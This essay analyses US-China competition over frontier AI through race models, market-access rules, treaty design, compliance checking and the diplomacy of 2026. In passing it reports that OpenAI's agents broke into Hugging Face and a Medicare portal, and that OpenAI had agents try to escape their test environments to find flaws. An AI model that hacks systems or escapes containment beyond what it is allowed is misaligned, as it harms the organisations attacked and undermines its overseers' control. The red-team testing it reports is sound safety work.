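*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states competing to use a powerful new technology. Their knowledge of it grows by chance through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, use a limited version, or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the top level of knowledge the technology is safe, so states have some reason to wait. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, with *e* below 1, so losing is always better than disaster.

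If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning with what it has, it waits, and the race is safer than if the two states were tied. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it doesn't understand well. In that case, the race becomes safer if the trailing state catches up, because with more knowledge it can compete just as effectively at lower risk. The paper compares this to runners near the finish, where those far behind give up but those only somewhat behind may be tempted to cut a corner.

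The two race models therefore disagree about whether a leader makes the race more dangerous by slowing down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead is always more dangerous when capabilities are public, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it can be safer if it stops a desperate rival from gambling. China could be the kind of rival that gambles, because it is months rather than years behind and relations are hostile. But its chip shortage may leave it too little chance of winning to make a gamble worthwhile. Neither model settles whether China would gamble, and staying as far ahead as possible isn't necessarily the safe policy.

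Safety improvements can also raise the overall risk in this model, though lower enmity never does. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, the leader and the state behind both use their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. Above about 20%, both hold off while the gap between them lasts, at least in the safest equilibrium. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start using a version they had been too afraid to use.

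### Which game are the United States and China in?

Americans disagree about how China would respond to American restraint. Trump treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize. He wrote of an American slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze with China until both governments can be sure that AI won't escape human control. Her proposal makes sense if each side would rather hold back as long as the other does.

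China's laws are some evidence of what its government fears. Its main binding rules cover recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023), generative AI services (2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (2025). They deal mostly with what the public sees. The generative AI rules require output to respect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and commit the government to promoting innovation.

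China's generative AI rules don't apply to an organisation that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a dangerous model and run it internally without being subject to them. If a Chinese laboratory had an accident like OpenAI's Medicare breach, these rules probably wouldn't cover it, although China's laws against hacking would still apply.

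Chinese documents do discuss catastrophe, but with less legal force. The voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and updated in 2025, warns that AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and might one day escape human control. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring of AI risks, but only in general terms. China reviews services before release, but its main rules don't require plans for catastrophic risk. The American state laws require such plans but no review before release.

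Chinese officials say they want both speed and safety. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can safely accelerate without working brakes. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that a few countries and companies might keep the technology to themselves.

The developers are more openly ambitious. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal in September 2025. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, signed an international pledge in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep severe risks below an acceptable level. Brandt's point applies here too, since a country or company that planned to race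 would also have good reason to make such a pledge.

### Fast follower or concealed racer

One interpretation, Alexander's, is that China is a fast follower in AI models and hopes to win by using them more widely. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this, because its main targets concern adoption. The government aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

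The opposing reading is that China is racing to build the most powerful AI systems and hiding how hard it is trying. In 2017 China adopted a national plan to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the state has spent heavily on domestic chips. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the United States set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence first. Critics pointed out that the commission had published little evidence of a comparable Chinese project.

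China's current emphasis on adoption is weaker evidence of its intentions than it seems, because the country lacks chips. A government that wanted to race but couldn't get enough chips would also encourage factories and hospitals to use the models it had. Better evidence would be whether China already gives an unusually large share of its chips to a single developer or military laboratory, and what it does when chips become plentiful.

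If China is a follower, an American slowdown would probably slow it too, since it would have fewer new models to copy. If it is already racing as fast as its chips allow, it would keep going and catch up. The worst case for a unilateral rule is an intermediate one, in which China has chips in commercial use and moves them into frontier training once it sees a chance to overtake. A long halt is much more likely to give it that chance than a reporting duty or a one-month review.

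### How much it matters to come second

A country has less reason to exploit its rival's restraint if coming second would do it little harm. Askell and colleagues point out that companies often do well by entering a market late. They learn from the leader's research, face less uncertainty about customers and regulation, and can adapt more easily. AI development may also have no end point, in which case a country that falls six months behind can recover.

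Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. This monopoly gave the United States influence, but not lasting control over its rival.

An AI lead could be worth more if progress comes in sudden jumps. Askell and colleagues ask what a company could do with cyber weapons more than ten years ahead of everyone else's. AI that speeds up AI research might also make a lead worth more, even without a jump, because a lead of a few months would then mean a growing gap in ability. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' skill at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought much of the increase came from AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

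That estimate makes it harder to dismiss the fear of coming second. But faster progress widens the leader's advantage only if rivals don't speed up as well, and they have AI research assistants too. A lead matters little if rivals can copy it within months, but it could matter a great deal if it lets a country block them. Nobody has yet seen AI produce a lead that blocks rivals, so estimates of *g* depend mostly on whether people expect it to.

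### The companies' pauses of 2026

Developers' behaviour provides limited evidence about how competitors respond to restraint. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but in August OpenAI said that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to hold back.

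In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for a slowdown, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and international coordination on the pace of progress. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down. Altman did respond to a competitor's example, but a company gives up much less by inviting evaluators in than by delaying a model.

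OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model got limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company had AI agents try to break out of their test environments, then fixed the flaws the agents found.

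OpenAI's competitors kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, during OpenAI's pause, and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface the same day, and Google announced a workplace agent the day after. These releases show that public support for a slower pace hadn't stopped new products within a month. They don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pause, because a company has to train a model long before selling it.

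The clearest case of voluntary restraint is Amodei's announcement, in an essay on 30 November, that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, but almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to ruin the company. In the same essay, Amodei rejected a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

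It is too soon to tell from competitors' training decisions how they will respond to the delay. OpenAI's two pauses are also poor tests of whether restraint spreads, because the company was reacting to its own accidents and its competitors had no reason to think it would stop for long.

Even a clear pattern among these companies would be a weak guide to what states do. One government can impose the same law on all the American developers, and staff who change jobs carry news between them. A company that falls behind loses customers and money, while a government that falls behind may fear for its survival. A government can also hide a military project from its rivals more easily than a listed company can hide a training run from its investors.

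Two governments can sign an agreement to slow down AI development without fear of antitrust law, but companies that make one risk being sued. In September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The smaller companies' reaction may be more informative about China than the leaders' pledges. David Bellamy works at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, which he estimates is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere made a similar complaint about companies privately coordinating a slowdown.

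China is about as far behind as Bellamy's institute and could object for the same reason, since a mutual freeze would keep it in second place. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal that could answer this objection, in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of leading are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

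## Rules and agreements designed to limit leakage

Such a bargain needs two willing governments, but one government can reduce leakage by itself, mainly by imposing a duty on any company that sells a model in its market, wherever the company trained it. Most current AI laws work this way.

### Rules that follow the product

California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, bans shops in the state from selling pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, wherever the farms are. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so a farmer in Iowa has to follow the rule or give up those customers. Pork producers sued, arguing that one state was regulating farms in the rest of the country, but the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023.

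The EU's AI Act has a similar reach. A developer outside the EU that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must appoint a representative there. The European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Moving its headquarters would not lower that maximum. New York's law likewise covers any company that deploys a frontier model in the state. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a developer by the compute it trains with, without mentioning location. In practice, California can enforce the law only against companies with a tie to the state, and it would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no American assets.

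The earlier condition for a rule to backfire was that *Lm* exceeds 1, where *L* is the leakage rate and *m* is how much more dangerous development is abroad. Suppose that only a share *u* of the displaced work goes to developers beyond the rule's reach, while the other foreign developers comply and become as safe as those at home. The rule then raises world risk only if

*L*[*um* + (1 − *u*)] > 1

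With 60% leakage and development abroad twice as dangerous, the rule in the earlier example added 2 units of risk. If *u* is 30%, the left-hand side falls from 1.2 to 0.78, and the same rule removes 2.2 units. This assumes that work abroad is more dangerous because the rules there are lax. If the danger comes from how a hostile government intends to use the model, a safety test won't remove it.

### The Brussels effect

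A rule in one large market can also change what companies do elsewhere. Companies often find it easier to follow EU rules worldwide than to make a separate product for Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded that parts of the AI Act, then a draft, would have this effect. They expected large American companies to adopt some of its requirements outside Europe, and other governments to copy some of them. Their strongest prediction was for systems that the draft called high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's original proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so their argument applies less directly to frontier development.

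Whether a company treats Europe separately depends on what that costs. The figures in this table are invented.

| Duty | Extra cost of applying it everywhere | Cost of treating Europe separately | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model during training | Almost nothing, since one test covers every copy | $5 billion for a second training run | Apply it everywhere |
| Block certain answers | $50 million in lost sales elsewhere | $5 million for a filter | Make a European version |
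| Wait three months before release | $2 billion in lost sales elsewhere | Almost nothing | Delay Europe only |

A company may leave a country's market if complying with its rules costs more than the company earns there. Duties that apply early in a model's development will probably spread abroad, while a waiting period before release probably will not. A duty to protect the model's weights should also spread, since a thief can steal any copy.

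Apple's behaviour fits this pattern. It switched the iPhone to the EU's standard charging port worldwide in 2023, because making two kinds of phone would have been awkward. When another EU law required it to allow rival app stores in 2024, it allowed them only in the EU, because it can change software settings by country. But cost isn't the only influence. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers everywhere, while Facebook changed its terms so that most users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary.

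The evidence from frontier AI is harder to interpret. The developers that signed the EU's code of practice, including xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, generally publish one safety framework for the whole company, as the Brussels effect would predict. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written such frameworks before the Act's duties applied, so the law may have done little more than hold them to an existing practice. Several companies have also delayed products only in Europe. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, accept that the EU has exported its digital rules, but point out that many AI companies have refused to release models to Europeans.

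Other governments have partly followed the EU. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also regulates AI by risk and puts extra duties on models trained with a lot of compute. But New York took its thresholds from California's law rather than the EU's.

### What market rules miss

A company can avoid a rule that covers only models on the market by never selling its model. According to the AI Act's preamble, a developer that uses its own model only internally hasn't placed it on the market, as long as the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU. But a model can do harm before anyone can buy it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the Medicare portal. This gap will widen if developers keep their best models in-house to speed up their own research. California's law partly closes it by requiring large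 developers to report on the risks of internal use, but a foreign developer with no business in the state can ignore the requirement.

Open-weight models create a second gap. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download its models' weights and run them on their own computers. Meta tried to keep some of its open-weight models out of the EU with a licence that denied permission to people and companies based there. Such a licence won't stop a criminal group from using the models, even if it stops a bank.

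A market rule also gives regulators no leverage over a developer that doesn't need the market. Many Chinese companies want foreign customers. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, according to its share prospectus. But a military laboratory has no customers to lose, and the AI Act exempts models that governments use only for defence or national security.

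### Border measures

Carbon policy has a more direct remedy for leakage. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Once the charge is fully in place, an importer will pay the European permit price for the emissions from making the goods, minus any carbon price the producer has paid at home. If making a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions, and permits cost €80 per tonne of emissions, of which the producer has paid €30 at home, the importer owes 2 × (80 − 30), or €100. The deduction gives the producer's government a reason to tax carbon itself, because it can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe.

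In Branger and Quirion's collection of modelling studies, the average leakage rate fell from 14% to 6% when the policy included border measures. Some leakage remains because a border charge doesn't help European steelmakers sell abroad, and it doesn't prevent leakage through lower world fuel prices.

The AI equivalent of a carbon border charge would probably be a condition of entry, such as requiring developers to prove their models safe. Carbon emissions rise with each tonne of steel produced, so a government can charge by the tonne. But most of the danger from a frontier model comes from a single training run and the model's capabilities, regardless of how many customers the developer has in a particular country.

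*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains why a country might need to make verified safety a condition of market access. Compute and accumulated knowledge keep making it cheaper to have AI do a task, but checking the result takes human time, which stays scarce. As the gap grows, a company can profit by deploying unchecked systems while everyone else bears the risk, and careful companies lose business to reckless ones. Catalini and colleagues want public investment in verification, coordination among democracies, and liability rules that make companies pay for rare disasters. If a careful developer spends $25 million on checks and a foreign competitor spends nothing, requiring both to verify safety before selling in a market removes the competitor's cost advantage there.

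Their argument also shows why this would be difficult. If skilled checkers are scarce, foreign developers may wait months for approval, and a government could prolong the wait to protect its own companies. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same problems, which would create false confidence. An importing country would also need access to a foreign laboratory, or it would have to trust the exporter's documents.

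Trade law allows some conditions of this kind. In the 1990s the United States banned imports of shrimp from countries whose fishing boats didn't protect sea turtles from their nets. The World Trade Organization first ruled against how the United States applied the ban, because the United States treated countries unequally. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that let exporters use other methods if they protected turtles equally well. A safety condition for AI would be easier to defend if it recognised equivalent foreign tests, including Chinese ones.

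### Treaties that wait for enough members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined trade restrictions with a minimum level of participation. Members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This kept factories from moving to a non-member and still selling to members. The treaty would take effect only once it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so early members didn't have to worry about acting almost alone.

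A three-state example shows what a threshold can do. Restraint costs a state 10 and brings it a benefit of 4, as in the first example of a safety law, but here it also brings 4 to each of the other two states. If only one state restrains itself, it loses 6. If all three do, each receives a benefit of 12 at a cost of 10, for a gain of 2. The table also shows the results for a benefit of 6 to each state.

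| States in the treaty | Member's payoff, benefit 4 | Outsider's payoff, benefit 4 | Member's payoff, benefit 6 | Outsider's payoff, benefit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | – | 8 | – |

With a benefit of 4, a state that leaves the full treaty would get 8 if the other two carried on. But those two would each lose 2, so they would stop too, and the state that left would get 0. A treaty that takes effect only with all three members is therefore stable.

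With a benefit of 6, cooperation is worth more, but the full treaty is harder to sustain. If one state leaves, the other two still gain 2 each, so they stay in the treaty and the outsider gets 12 instead of 8. They could threaten to abandon the treaty unless all three join, but the third state may not believe them, because they would each lose 2 by carrying out the threat.

Scott Barrett identified this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty that no member wants to leave can have many members, but mainly when full cooperation would add little to what countries do separately. He credits much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions, which made staying outside expensive. In the example with a benefit of 6, a trade penalty of more than 4 would make the outsider join.

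Free riding may be a less serious problem for frontier AI than for climate change, because so few states can train the most capable models. If only the United States and China matter, a treaty between them has full participation. If either left, it could free ride only on the other's unilateral rule.

A government can write the same kind of condition into its own law. It could require tests immediately and make a limit on training take effect only after China adopts one. Before 2010, the EU tried this with climate policy by promising to cut emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever happened, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. The offer didn't persuade the others, and the EU never moved to the 30% target, so it avoided making the larger cut alone.

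Thresholds in nature can also make cooperation easier if countries know where they are. In an experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) gave groups of ten people money they could spend to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Most groups avoided it when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. When they knew only a range, they nearly always failed, because each player was tempted to bet that contributing slightly less would be enough. Countries negotiating over AI face similar uncertainty, since nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. They could agree on a compute limit, but each would suspect that training slightly above it was safe.

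### Paying the weakest link

The least careful state sets everyone's level of protection when, for example, several states hold equally dangerous models that could be stolen. Countries then have less reason to leave a treaty, but they may disagree about how strict it should be. Caparrós and Finus (2020) show in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-Link Technology* that only countries that differ from one another need an agreement, and that it achieves nothing unless some members can pay others. With such payments, differences between countries can make an agreement easier to sustain.

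In the earlier weakest-link model, a country that gained only two fifths as much from protection as its partner held that partner at 2 units of protection. Suppose that such a country, C, holds back two others, A and B. If all three moved up to 3 units, A and B would each gain 4.5, but C would lose 1.2 and would refuse. If A and B each pay C 1, all three benefit, with net gains of 3.5 each for A and B and 0.8 for C.

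After 1991 the United States similarly paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet republics. For AI, C might be a country that hosts copies of a dangerous model in its data centres but has little money for security, and the aid might be equipment and training.

Countries can then free ride again, this time on each other's payments. B would gain even if it paid the whole 1.2 itself, so A may wait for B to pay. The United States and China might each prefer that the other help a third country guard its data centres, particularly if the help gives the donor access to them.

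### Checking compliance

A state will hold back only if it can find out whether its rival has done the same. Chips are probably the most practical thing to count. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of chip, running for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed. They would use around 40 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. Inspectors could compare chip sales with the chips they find in data centres, and look for large new electricity users. They would need access to computer records to tell whether a known data centre was training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Each year, better chips and methods will make an equally dangerous run easier to hide.

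Detection can deter cheating without being certain. In the earlier payoff table with a prize of 15, a state that races while its rival holds back gets 3, and each gets −16 if both race. If the rival has a probability *p* of noticing early and racing too, cheating yields an average of 3(1 − *p*) − 16*p*, which is negative once *p* is above about 16%. With a prize of 30, *p* has to be above 53%. Speed also matters, because when the leader is only four to seven months ahead, inspectors who take six months to discover a secret training run may be too late.

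An agreement on testing models is harder to verify than one on chips, because inspectors have to see how a model behaves and perhaps how the company trained it. A government that lets inspectors count its chips might still refuse inspectors who could copy its best model.

### The case against treaties

McBride and Thierer think the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but not sign binding limits. They argue that even people within one country disagree about what a safe or "aligned" model is, so governments with different values won't agree. Monitoring would require access to models, data and code that companies and governments want to keep secret. They also expect states to cheat when their security is at stake, so a rival could catch up while the United States kept its word. They expect authoritarian states to use the negotiations to weaken international norms.

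The argument about definitions works better against treaties on fairness or human rights than against a limit on compute or a duty to report that an AI agent has hacked a hospital. The argument about access is stronger, and so is the argument about cheating where nobody can inspect. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

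Treaties have bound illiberal nations before, so McBride and Thierer go too far when they claim that global AI safety agreements never will. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under a 1987 treaty that let American inspectors visit its bases. China joined the Montreal Protocol, and when factories in eastern China broke the ban on one of the chemicals after 2012, air samples from South Korea and Japan revealed the violation. Emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run, so an AI treaty would depend much more on cooperation inside the country being monitored.

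*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that countries struggle to control a cross-border technology with their own rules, and proposes a global framework centred on the United Nations. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. McBride and Thierer also doubt that a country can do much alone, but they conclude that America should stay ahead, while the report calls for including all countries. A body with nearly 200 members would give a voice to countries that bear the risk without developing frontier AI. It would also take much longer to agree on a limit than a group of only the few states that have to observe it.

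### Where diplomacy stands

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, two months before Dario Amodei's essay of almost the same name. Neither could bind a government, and the United States and China have since reached only modest agreements.

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that the White House said it would meet by November. The Chinese statement, quoted in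 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Chinese negotiators wanted the next session to deal with practical details, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Shared methods would make it easier for each country to recognise the other's tests, but neither side proposed a limit on training. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

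Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the meeting included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so it wouldn't slow frontier development in either country even if both complied fully.

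Public reporting doesn't settle whether the formal dialogue met in November as planned. Abiri, the critic of the "Regulation Sacrifice", argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) on 24 November that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption with the article still listed the session as due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and reported that both governments had confirmed it. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

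Trump's position leaves room for both cooperation and racing. On 20 November he said that the United States and China could set up safeguards together, and repeated that whoever wins the race wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He argues that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

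The incident channel also depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A government can't warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have hidden. A unilateral reporting rule therefore helps prepare for an agreement, and has few drawbacks if the agreement never comes. The United States has made only part of that preparation so far, because no federal statute requires such reports.
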